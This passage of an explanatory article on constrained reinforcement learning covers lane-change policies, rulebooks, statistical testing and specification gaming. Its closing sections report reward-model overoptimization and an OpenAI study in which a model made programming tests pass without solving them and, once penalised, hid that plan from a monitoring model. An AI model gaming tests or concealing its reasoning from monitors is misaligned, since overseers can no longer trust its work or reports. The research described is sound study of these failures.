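where S(s′) is the set of actions the rules allow in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. With the restriction, the left road is worth 1, so the car turns right and gets 2. The restriction also speeds up training because the agent doesn't have to learn about forbidden routes. In small problems of this kind, it needed 25 percent fewer samples than Q-learning with a penalty when there was one forbidden route, and up to 90 percent fewer when there were ten.

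### Lane changes on a German motorway

Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on lane changes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Every two seconds the policy chose to stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handled speed and distance. The reward was highest at the desired speed. There were three kinds of constraint:

- *Safety*: a lane change must leave enough room to other vehicles and keep the car on the road.
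- *Keeping right*, as German law requires: the car must move right if its own lane and the one to the right are both clear for at least 10 seconds of driving. It may not move left if its own lane and the one to the left are equally clear.
- *Comfort*: the car may change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds.

The first two can be checked for each action separately. The third depends on what the car does next, so the researchers trained a network to predict the number of lane changes over the next one to five steps. The five-step prediction is the current lane change, if there is one, plus the prediction for the four steps after it. Future lane changes are not discounted, so a threshold of 2 means two lane changes. The threshold limits the expected number, so the car can sometimes exceed it.

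The researchers compared the method with two kinds of penalty, one in the reward and one in the training loss, and tried 50 combinations of weights for each. The resulting policies either drove fast and broke many rules or drove slowly and broke few. Only the constrained policy stayed close to its desired speed without breaking any rule. A policy trained without constraints, with its actions filtered only after training, never changed lanes.

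This is good evidence for filtering during training, but weaker evidence against penalties. The penalty for not keeping right grew with every lane to the left, even when the car was overtaking legally, so those policies were trained on a different rule from the one they were tested on. The paper calls the penalty in the loss a Lagrangian method, but its weights stayed fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a multiplier that adapts to violations would have worked.

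Kalweit and colleagues also trained a policy on about 5,000 lane changes by human drivers from HighD, a dataset with 147 hours of driving filmed from above on German motorways. They tested this policy and the one trained in simulation only in simulated traffic. The two did equally well with 20 to 40 vehicles but differed more with 50 or more.

### When other drivers cut in

A filter is only as good as its check of which actions are safe. Yan and colleagues based theirs on whether the car is a safe distance from four vehicles, those in front and behind in its own lane and in the next one. Each distance is either safe or not, which gives 16 combinations, and a table lists the allowed actions for each. If only the vehicle in front is too close, for example, the car may slow down or change lanes.

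They trained 11 networks, one for all four actions (speed up, hold speed, slow down and change lanes) and 10 for smaller sets of these actions. If the table forbids the first network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses next. They tested the system in CARLA, in ordinary traffic and in traffic where other cars sometimes forced their way into its lane. The table below gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision.

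| Test | Lagrangian method | Simple filter | Simple filter with lane mapping | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 96.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joining the motorway | 57.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaving the motorway | 40.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Two lanes, with cut-ins | 37.9 | 38.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Joining, with cut-ins | 48.7 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
| Leaving, with cut-ins | 64.2 | 66.6 | 85.8 | 92.7 |

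In ordinary traffic, the simple filter did almost as well as the full method. In two-lane traffic with cut-ins, most of the improvement came from the lane mapping, which helped more than the additional networks. The mapping gives the filter a better definition of "in front". For example, it treats a vehicle that straddles the lane marking as being in both lanes, so the filter detects a cut-in sooner.

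The tests measured collisions, not traffic offences. Speeds were also low for a motorway, with the car limited to 36 km/h and the surrounding traffic starting at about 20 km/h. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. Even under these conditions, about one in 14 episodes with cut-ins on two lanes ended in a collision.

### Planning several seconds ahead

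A table of safe actions covers only the present, whereas *model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of how vehicles move to plan the next few seconds. It searches for the best sequence of steering and acceleration that satisfies the constraints at every step, carries out only the first step and then plans again. A car with a long enough planning horizon brakes for a red light in time, because any plan that starts braking too late violates a constraint at a later step.

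Planning has to be fast, so many systems simplify the problem around the previous plan and search only for small improvements to it. A car behind a slow lorry may keep refining its plan to follow the lorry and never consider overtaking.

In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) use a policy from constrained reinforcement learning to suggest a different starting plan, which model predictive control (MPC) then refines. They trained the policy with a separate multiplier for each state. They ran 1,000 episodes with each method on a simulated three-lane motorway. In light traffic, 62.5 percent of episodes with MPC alone ended in a collision or with the car off the road, compared with 30.8 percent for the policy alone and 21.5 percent for the combination. In dense traffic, the figures were 78.8, 54.0 and 35.3 percent.

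The combination was clearly safer than either part, but a failure in one episode out of five is far from acceptable on a real road. The failures possibly occurred because Fischer and colleagues allowed the planner to break the collision constraints at a high penalty. They did this because when no plan satisfies the constraints, the optimization problem has no solution and the car has no instructions. Most practical planners need some fallback of this kind, which means deciding which requirement can be broken.

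### When rules conflict

Traffic rules conflict too. Suppose a van has broken down on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A car behind the van must not hit anything, must not cross the line and must not block the road. If nothing is coming the other way, it has three options:

| Option | Collision | Blocks the road | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | No | Yes | 0 seconds |
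| Pass close to the van | No | No | 4 seconds |
| Pass with a wide berth | No | No | 7 seconds |

If all three rules are constraints with a threshold of zero, no policy is feasible. During training, the multipliers for crossing the line and for blocking the road would both keep rising, and the car's behaviour would depend on which was larger when training stopped. Replacing the rule about blocking the road with a reward for progress makes the problem feasible, but the optimal policy is then to wait until the van is towed away.

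With fixed weights, whether the car passes the van depends on the tuning. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each minute of delay and w points for each second across the line, and the van will be there for 20 minutes. Passing takes 4 seconds across the line, so the car passes if 4w is less than 20. It passes at w = 1 and waits at w = 6. But at w = 1 it would also cross the line for 8 seconds to overtake a moving tractor if this saved more than 8 minutes, which is what the line is there to prevent.

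A third approach ranks the rules. Avoiding a collision comes first, then not blocking the road, then not crossing the line. The car compares its options on the highest rule and uses the next one only to break ties. All three options avoid a collision, but waiting blocks the road, so the car rejects it. Of the two ways to pass, the car chooses the one close to the van because it spends less time on the wrong side of the line. If there is oncoming traffic, passing would risk a collision, so the car waits. The car therefore crosses the line only when a higher rule requires it.

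In 2019, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules for automated driving by priority, in what they called *rulebooks*. Each rule has a score for how badly a trip violates it, and some rules can have equal rank or no fixed order between them. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is *lexicographic* learning, named after the way a dictionary orders words. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues published algorithms for it in 2022. One method trains in stages. It first finds the lowest achievable violation of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second rule while holding the first at that level, and so on down the list. Each later stage is a constrained problem that takes its thresholds from the stages before it. In principle there is always a feasible policy, because each threshold is a level that some policy has already reached.

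Simple rankings already appear in the systems above. Kalweit and colleagues give safety priority whenever their constraints conflict. When all four distances are too short, the table of Yan and colleagues allows the car only to hold its speed. A lawyer might object, and perhaps prefer the car to brake, since the driver behind is responsible for keeping a distance.

### What ranking gets wrong

A strict ranking gives a higher rule absolute priority, however small the difference. If passing the van carries a collision risk of 2 in 10 million and waiting carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, the car waits. Risks are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would hardly ever matter. The usual fix is a tolerance, such as treating all risks below 1 in a million as equal. Somebody then has to choose a number again, and above the tolerance the top rule still overrides all the others. Training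 also estimates such small risks poorly, so estimation errors may determine what the car does.

When rules are strictly ranked, no number of violations of a lower rule can outweigh one violation of a higher rule. If keeping the road clear ranks above staying on the correct side of the line, a car might drive past a kilometre of stationary traffic on the wrong side. The right order can also change with the circumstances, because crossing a solid line is a minor matter on a straight, empty street but very dangerous before a blind bend.

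Lawmakers often avoid conflicts between rules by writing exceptions. The UK Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe and necessary. With that exception in the formula, a stationary van causes no conflict. Exceptions are more precise than a ranking of the rules, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the car has to recognise when they apply, for example by telling a broken-down van from one waiting at a red light.

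Some stopped vehicles must not be passed at all. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. A video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 similar incidents, at least five of them after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. That month, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The cause may be unrelated to how the software ranks rules, but a rulebook that let cars cross a line to pass any stopped vehicle would lead to the same offence unless a higher-ranked rule made an exception for school buses.

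### Learning rules from human drivers

Much of what drivers expect of each other is not in any law, such as how early to brake or how much room to leave a cyclist who looks unsteady. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, try to learn such unwritten rules from recordings of traffic in Germany. Their model gives every change from one moment to the next a score φ, which is low for changes that are common among human drivers and high for unusual ones:

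$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto e^{-\varphi(s_t,\, s_{t+1})} .$$

A planner then searches for a route that keeps φ at or below 0.05 and stays within explicit limits on speed, acceleration and the distance to the vehicle in front.

The paper's headline result is a violation rate of 0.0 percent for DRIVE, but this covers only the learned rule. On the first set of recordings from an urban junction, the three methods it was compared with also scored 0.00 percent. On the second set, DRIVE scored 0.08 percent and one of the others scored 0.00. The results for the explicit speed and motion limits are more informative. DRIVE's planner broke these limits 3.9 percent of the time on the first set and 5.8 percent on the second, with collision rates of 1.2 and 3.3 percent. According to the text, DRIVE had the lowest average violation rate of all the methods, but in the paper's own table Constrained Policy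 Optimization did slightly better on both sets.

Even with better results, rules learned from recordings would reflect what drivers do, which isn't always what the law requires. If most people on a road drive 10 km/h too fast, a model trained on them will learn that this is normal. Learned rules are therefore best suited to matters the law leaves open, with the written rules as separate constraints.

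### Traffic rules as a reward

Dagda and colleagues put written rules into the reward instead. They start from a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state and produces steering and throttle commands and a written explanation. The model first learned to imitate an automatic driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA.

In the second stage, the model proposes four actions for each image. A simple model of the car's motion predicts where each action would take the car, and a program checks the result against three parts of the Highway Code: suitable speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. An action earns 1 point for each rule it follows and loses 1 for each it breaks, averaged over the rules that apply. It also gets a small bonus for following more rules and a penalty for differing from the automatic driver's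 action.

With the best of three training algorithms, the share of checks that the model passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent on about 3,600 new images. The average hides large differences between the rules:

| Rule | Score after imitation | Score after training on rules |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 1 means the model always followed the rule when it applied, and −1 means it always broke the rule. The imitating model never slowed down properly for pedestrians. It also kept to a suitable speed on icy roads only 43.6 percent of the time, apparently because the automatic driver it copied drove too fast on ice. Training on the rules corrected both faults, which imitation alone could not have done.

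The score for following distance hardly improved. A score of 0.80 means that the model still broke the rule in about one in ten of the images where it applied. The paper also gives a violation rate of 5.9 percent, probably as a share of a larger set of images. Dagda and colleagues suggest that the rule is hard to learn because the required distance keeps changing with the traffic. The reward may also contribute, because the model can offset a short gap by keeping other rules or staying close to the automatic driver's actions. A constraint on following distance would have increased the weight of that rule for as long as violations exceeded the limit.

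The perfect score for giving way also needs some caution, because it measures whether the car starts to slow down as required, not whether it lets the pedestrian cross. A second vision-language model identifies from the image which rules apply, in both training and testing, so if it fails to detect a pedestrian, the program records no violation. In these tests, the driving model only predicted actions for recorded images and never controlled a car, so its mistakes could not build up over a trip.

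## Checking a trained policy

A constrained training run often ends with a logged average cost close to the threshold. This is weak evidence that the policy is ready for use, because the log covers only the training conditions and mostly records policies that were still changing. Several further checks cover most of what the log leaves out, but a policy that passes them all may still keep to the limit in a way its designer never intended.

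### The spread of costs

A limit on mean cost allows individual episodes to exceed it, so a designer also needs to know the share of episodes over the limit and the average cost of the worst 1 percent.

A trained policy's return can vary widely from episode to episode. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained simulated robots to keep working when an attacker slightly alters their sensor readings. Under one kind of attack, a two-legged walker averaged a return of 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so the average is a poor guide to any single episode.

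The most important statistic depends on the constraint. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a limit on the expected use of a resource per episode from a limit on total use over all episodes, which must hold with high probability. If a factory has a fixed supply of fuel for the month, its engineers need to know how often monthly use exceeds the supply, which the average use per shift doesn't show.

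The mean is uncertain after only a few tests. Suppose a robot averages 22 percent torque over five trials, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the limit is 25 percent. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95 percent upper bound on its true average is 26.8 percent, so the robot could still be over the limit. With ten trials and the same mean and spread, the bound falls to 24.9 percent, just under the limit.

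The tests should also use the version of the policy that will run. Designers often train a randomized policy and then switch off the randomness, which can break a constraint. In the two-state example with a 0.6 probability of starting on the left, the best feasible policy moves two thirds of the time. A version that always takes the most likely action would always move, which would exceed the limit.

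### How many trips are enough

Suppose a car may break a rule on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n independent trips without a violation would be $0.999^n$. This falls to 5 percent at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2 ,$$

so 2,995 trips without a violation show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answer.

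A test can also allow for a few violations, but it then needs more trips:

| Violations allowed | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 6,290 |

The designer has to pick a row before the test starts, because moving to the next row after each violation gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass.

A policy that stays within the permitted violation rate can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 2,995 trips without a violation. A car that breaks the rule on 1 trip in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. Such policies are more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few violations.

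Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. Sony's six-legged robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, but even if these had been a random sample, 19 successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 15 percent.

The calculation also assumes that trips are independent. Even three thousand trips on the same roads in one dry week provide little evidence about how the policy drives in snow.

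Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. If engineers test 20 unsafe policies, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64 percent. This can happen in ordinary development, when a team retrains and retests after each failure.

### Reading the multiplier

The Lagrange multiplier λ helps to diagnose a training run at no extra expense. At an exact solution, either λ is zero or the cost is exactly at its threshold. The most useful readings combine the two:

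| λ | Measured cost | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Below the threshold | The constraint does not bind, so the best policy would meet it anyway |
| Steady and positive | At the threshold | The constraint binds, and λ shows how much return it gives up per unit of cost |
| Rising steadily | Above the threshold and no longer falling | Probably no policy can meet the threshold |
| Rising steadily | Above the threshold but still falling | Training needs more time or a larger step size for λ |
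| Swinging widely | On both sides of the threshold | The step size is too large, or the policy jumps between two kinds of behaviour |

A steadily growing Lagrange multiplier may mean that no policy can meet the cost threshold, or that training is stuck at a poor policy. Training a policy only to minimise the cost helps to distinguish the two cases.

A multiplier λ near zero indicates only that the policy meets the limit under the training conditions. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained a simulated walker with a limit on joint velocity. The multiplier quickly fell to zero because the policy met the limit in the standard simulator. When they changed the length of the walker's thighs, the same policy broke the limit. λ could not reflect these violations because training had never included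 the other lengths.

### A well-tuned penalty as a comparison

To show its worth, a constrained method must beat a fixed-weight penalty whose weight has been properly tuned. The torque experiment by Tessler and colleagues could not establish this because the weights it tried were widely spaced. A fair search starts with one weight that leaves the constrained quantity above its limit and another that brings it well below, then tries several in between. Both methods should get the same total computing time, including the time spent on the search.

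The final λ from the constrained run is a good candidate for a fixed weight. The designer can train again from the start with λ held at that value. If the new policy is just as good, the constraint was useful for finding the weight, but the weight didn't need to change during training.

Andam and colleagues made a more careful comparison than most. They point out that existing methods for making policies robust to altered inputs add a penalty with a fixed weight, which is equivalent to a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. They replaced this weight with a learned multiplier that adjusts to a constraint, and chose every method's settings by grid search. They then tested each policy against 2,328 trained attackers. The table shows the lowest average return across three families of attack, first with a fixed weight and then with a learned one.

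| Type of penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 3,796 → 4,802 | 1,129 → 1,074 | 401 → 3,866 |
| Radial with SA | 4,614 → 3,728 | 1,054 → 1,487 | 3,977 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,397 → 4,670 | 1,151 → 1,157 | 4,444 → 1,603 |

The learned weight did better in six of the nine comparisons, though one of those six was nearly a tie. It did much worse in one, on Walker2d. The constraints were on return under attack rather than on a separate cost, so the results may not carry over to a torque limit. The learned versions also rescaled the penalty's effect on each update, which may account for part of the difference.

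The threshold needed tuning too. On HalfCheetah, the constrained version of Radial had a return of 4,680 under one kind of attack when the threshold allowed attacks to reduce the return by 20 percent, but only 888 when it allowed 10 percent. Andam and colleagues also chose which policies to report partly by their performance under attack, so new attackers would probably give somewhat lower numbers for all the methods.

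### When the simulator is wrong

Most policies in this field train in a simulator, which never matches the real system exactly. Optimisation makes the mismatch worse, because the best policy in the simulator may depend on the parts that are wrong. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) illustrates this with a five-state problem. In the simulator, the shortest route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system can't recover, so the simulator's optimal policy fails completely in reality.

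Mankowitz and colleagues measured how such errors affect whether a policy satisfies its constraints. They trained policies that stayed within their limits in ten simulated tasks, then altered the simulators, for example by lengthening the pole that a cart has to balance. As the changes grew, the return generally fell and the cost rose further above its limit.

One remedy is to train for the worst case. At each step, the simulator calculates what would happen next in its standard version and in three altered ones. The reward critic uses the lowest of these predictions and the cost critic uses the highest, so λ also responds to the worst-case cost. In tests on six tasks under conditions absent from training, this training lowered the average overshoot from 0.18 to 0.10 and raised the return from 673 to 734 with one learning algorithm. With another, overshoot fell from 0.19 to 0.10 and the return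 rose from 599 to 752.

An overshoot of 0.10 is still large, since the thresholds in the four tasks described in detail were 0.1 or 0.115. Making only the reward robust hardly reduced the overshoot, so the cost needs its own worst-case prediction. In one of the walker tasks, the robust policies stayed well below the limit, which suggests they were more cautious than necessary.

A more common approach, which takes less computation, is *domain randomisation*, in which each training episode uses slightly different physical properties, such as friction or mass. The constraint then applies to the average over these simulators, so a policy can satisfy it in training and still exceed the limit on the real system. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on hardware, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with domain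 randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines.

SPiDR makes the agent avoid situations that the simulators can't predict reliably. At each step, several simulators with different properties predict the next state from the same action. Training adds their disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa \, v(s,a),$$

where v is the variance of the predictions, summed over all the numbers that describe the state, and κ sets how much it counts. If the simulators agree that a slow turn leaves the robot upright but disagree about a fast one, the fast turn uses up more of the cost budget even if no simulated robot falls.

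With this change, both real machines stayed within their limits. The car also did its task better because the more cautious policy overshot its target less often. The Go1 lost no more performance than with domain randomisation alone. When As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, eight were enough and added little training time.

The safety proof holds only if κ is large enough to cover the gap between simulator and reality, and nobody knows the size of that gap in advance. The method also can't detect an error that all the simulators share. If none of them models a loose wheel, their predictions will agree but miss its effects.

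### Testing a policy before it runs

Engineers may have to decide whether to deploy a new policy that they can't safely try out. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a test called Dejavu for cases where an older, safe policy is already running on the real system. The test estimates the new policy's cost from recordings of the old one.

Importance sampling uses recordings of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. If the new policy brakes with probability 0.6 where the old one brakes with probability 0.5, a recorded braking action gets a weight of 1.2. These weights multiply over a run, reaching about 38 after 20 such actions, so a few recordings can dominate the estimate. The method therefore works best when the new policy stays close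 to the old one.

The decision uses a series of imaginary bets that the new policy is safe. Let Y be the weighted cost of a recorded run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the limit on the same scale. The capital starts at 1, and each run multiplies it by

$$1 + b\,(m - Y),$$

where b is the size of the bet. Low costs increase the capital and high costs reduce it. If the policy's true average cost is m or more, the capital has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. Engineers can therefore check after every run and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, without weakening the guarantee.

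The earlier calculation with 2,995 trips is a special case. If Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and m is 0.001, the largest permissible bet brings the capital to 20 after 2,995 clean trips, but one violation reduces it to zero. Dejavu bets at most half that much. At that limit, it would need 5,987 clean trips, but a violation would halve the capital, which another 1,386 clean trips would make up.

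Dejavu also deals with repeated testing. Engineers choose a total probability of ever approving an unsafe policy and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the sum never exceeds the total however many tests follow. Later tests need stronger evidence because their shares are smaller. Dejavu reduces this effect by passing each successful test's share on to the next test.

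The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. But a poor simulator tends to produce policies whose cost is closer to the limit, and these take more recordings to approve. When random variation in cost is the main difficulty, halving the gap between a policy's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on two simulated robots and a small grid, using a second, deliberately different simulator in place of the real system. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept to the limits and earned more reward than SPiDR and an older statistical test. Constrained Policy Optimization, which trained directly on the second simulator, earned the most reward but often broke the limits.

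Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real machine, and its assumptions are demanding. Recorded runs must be independent, conditions must stay the same, and the weights must stay below a known maximum. Dejavu cuts off weights that exceed this maximum, which makes the policy look safer than it is. The limit on discounted cost applies only to the average across runs, so a single run can exceed it.

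Another possibility is to keep adjusting after deployment. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, combine a trained policy with a network that predicts the immediate cost of each action. The policy's probabilities change according to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)} .$$

Suppose two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0. The probability of the first falls to 27 percent with λ = 1 and to 12 percent with λ = 2. After each episode, λ changes by the usual rule, without retraining.

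On unfamiliar tasks, this lowered the average cost in all five simulated environments but reduced the final return in four. It offers no guarantee, and λ can rise only after an episode has gone over budget. The network predicts only one step ahead, so it would not make a car brake early for a red light.

### Whether constraints prevent specification gaming

None of these checks test whether the cost measure captures what it is meant to. A policy can therefore pass all of them through specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated reward or cost while defeating its purpose.

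A constraint can limit reward gaming if the exploit adds to the constrained quantity. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point whenever its scanner registers a parcel, and it learns to wave the same parcel past the scanner repeatedly. If each wave adds 2 units of motor load and the robot has 100 units to spare per shift, it can collect at most 50 false points per shift. Without the limit, it could continue all day. But a limit on motor load does not restrict an exploit that needs no movement, such as parking with a parcel in front of a scanner that counts it every second.

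The policy can also learn to lower the measured cost without reducing the actual load. Training maximises r − λc, so at λ = 5, an action that makes the load sensor read one unit too low is worth 5 points. If a limit is hard to meet legitimately, λ rises, and the false reading becomes worth more. A minimum level of engagement has the same weakness, because engagement is only a proxy for what users value.

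### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test case whose stated objective deliberately differs from its true one. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The stated reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The true objective is the number of units that reach the bin.

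Osei first checked the gap with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, made no deliveries and scored 24.0 on the sensor. The other took dirt to the bin, averaging 3.6 deliveries, and scored almost the same, 23.9.

A neural network trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward, with extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin, learned to hide the dirt. In its final run, it scored 23, covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing. Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each cell the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end of the 40-step episode. A second network trained for 800 episodes with this cost subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight of 2.0. It also scored 23, but it delivered two units of dirt and covered no cells.

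The cost follows from an exact identity. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. The gain on the sensor over an episode therefore satisfies

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

If some mechanism kept every episode's cost at or below K, the number of units delivered would be at least the sensor gain minus K. For example, a robot that cleared four cells from the sensor's view with a cost of at most 1 must have delivered at least three units.

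This bound holds in every episode, which is much stronger than a limit on the average. But Osei never trained an agent with such a cap. The experiment used a fixed-weight penalty without a threshold, so it doesn't show how a constrained method would behave or how well an agent would learn under the cap.

The identity also reveals how much the designer had to know. Leaving out the extra guidance and discounting, the second agent's total reward is

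$$\text{sensor gain} - 2 \times \text{cost} = 2 \times \text{deliveries} - \text{sensor gain}.$$

With a weight of 1 instead of 2, it would be the number of deliveries. Osei never gave the agent the true objective directly, but the cost contains the missing information. A designer who could measure this cost could have rewarded deliveries instead. In real cases of specification gaming, the designer usually doesn't know all the exploits in advance.

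It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Osei added 20 recorded episodes of proper cleaning, which made up half of every training batch for the second agent but were not available to the first. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards delivering nothing. The penalty alone was apparently not enough, and no test used the demonstrations without the penalty.

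The reported numbers are also not quite consistent. Both agents started from the same layout and ended with a sensor score of 23, so their gains should be equal, but Osei lists them as 2 and 3. The second agent had a cost of 1 without covering anything, which means it ended the episode still carrying dirt. This contradicts Osei's conclusion that the agent no longer abandoned dirt.

Discounting may explain the abandoned dirt. The agent gets a point when it picks up dirt and loses 2 points at the end if it hasn't delivered the dirt. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point loss at least 14 steps away counts for less than a point gained now. The network's input also doesn't include the time left, so the agent can't tell when the penalty is close.

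The experiment used one small layout and one final run per agent, so it shows only that a penalty aimed at known exploits, together with demonstrations, can coincide with better behaviour. It provides almost no evidence about exploits nobody has thought of.

### The same problem in language models

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on that model. If this last step goes on too long, the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

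In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to prevent overoptimization. They trained a small language model to hold conversations, with a reward that combined two scores. For each score, they looked for the point beyond which increasing it made the conversations worse by an independent evaluation. They then used Lagrange multipliers to hold each score near that point instead of maximising it.

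Capping the flawed reward itself is a more direct defence than limiting a side effect, and it works even against exploits that nobody has identified. But finding the right cap requires a trustworthy evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures of text quality, which are proxies too. They also found that the best cap for one score depended on the other, so designers can't set the caps one at a time.

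In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. They trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters to maximise predicted helpfulness, while a multiplier kept the average predicted harm below a threshold. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 to about 2.5 percent.

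Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, later showed that this average has a familiar weakness, because very cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Suppose the limit is zero, nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20. The average is −0.7, so the chatbot meets the limit despite one very harmful answer. Their method counts only costs above zero, so excessive caution earns no credit. In their experiments, it made models safer.

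Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a statistical test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train the chatbot against a stricter limit than the one they need, then use separate data to calculate an upper bound on its average cost, and accept the chatbot only if that bound is within the real limit. This controls the risk of approving an unsafe chatbot by chance, but the test relies on the cost model to measure safety, so it would also pass a chatbot that has learned to give harmful responses that the cost model scores as low-cost.

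An experiment at OpenAI shows that this risk is real, though it used a penalty rather than a constraint. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning during training, the model cheated less at first. With further training, it learned to cheat without stating its plan, and the second model missed most of these cases. Designers who want to use a measure to check a policy therefore have good reason to keep it out of training.
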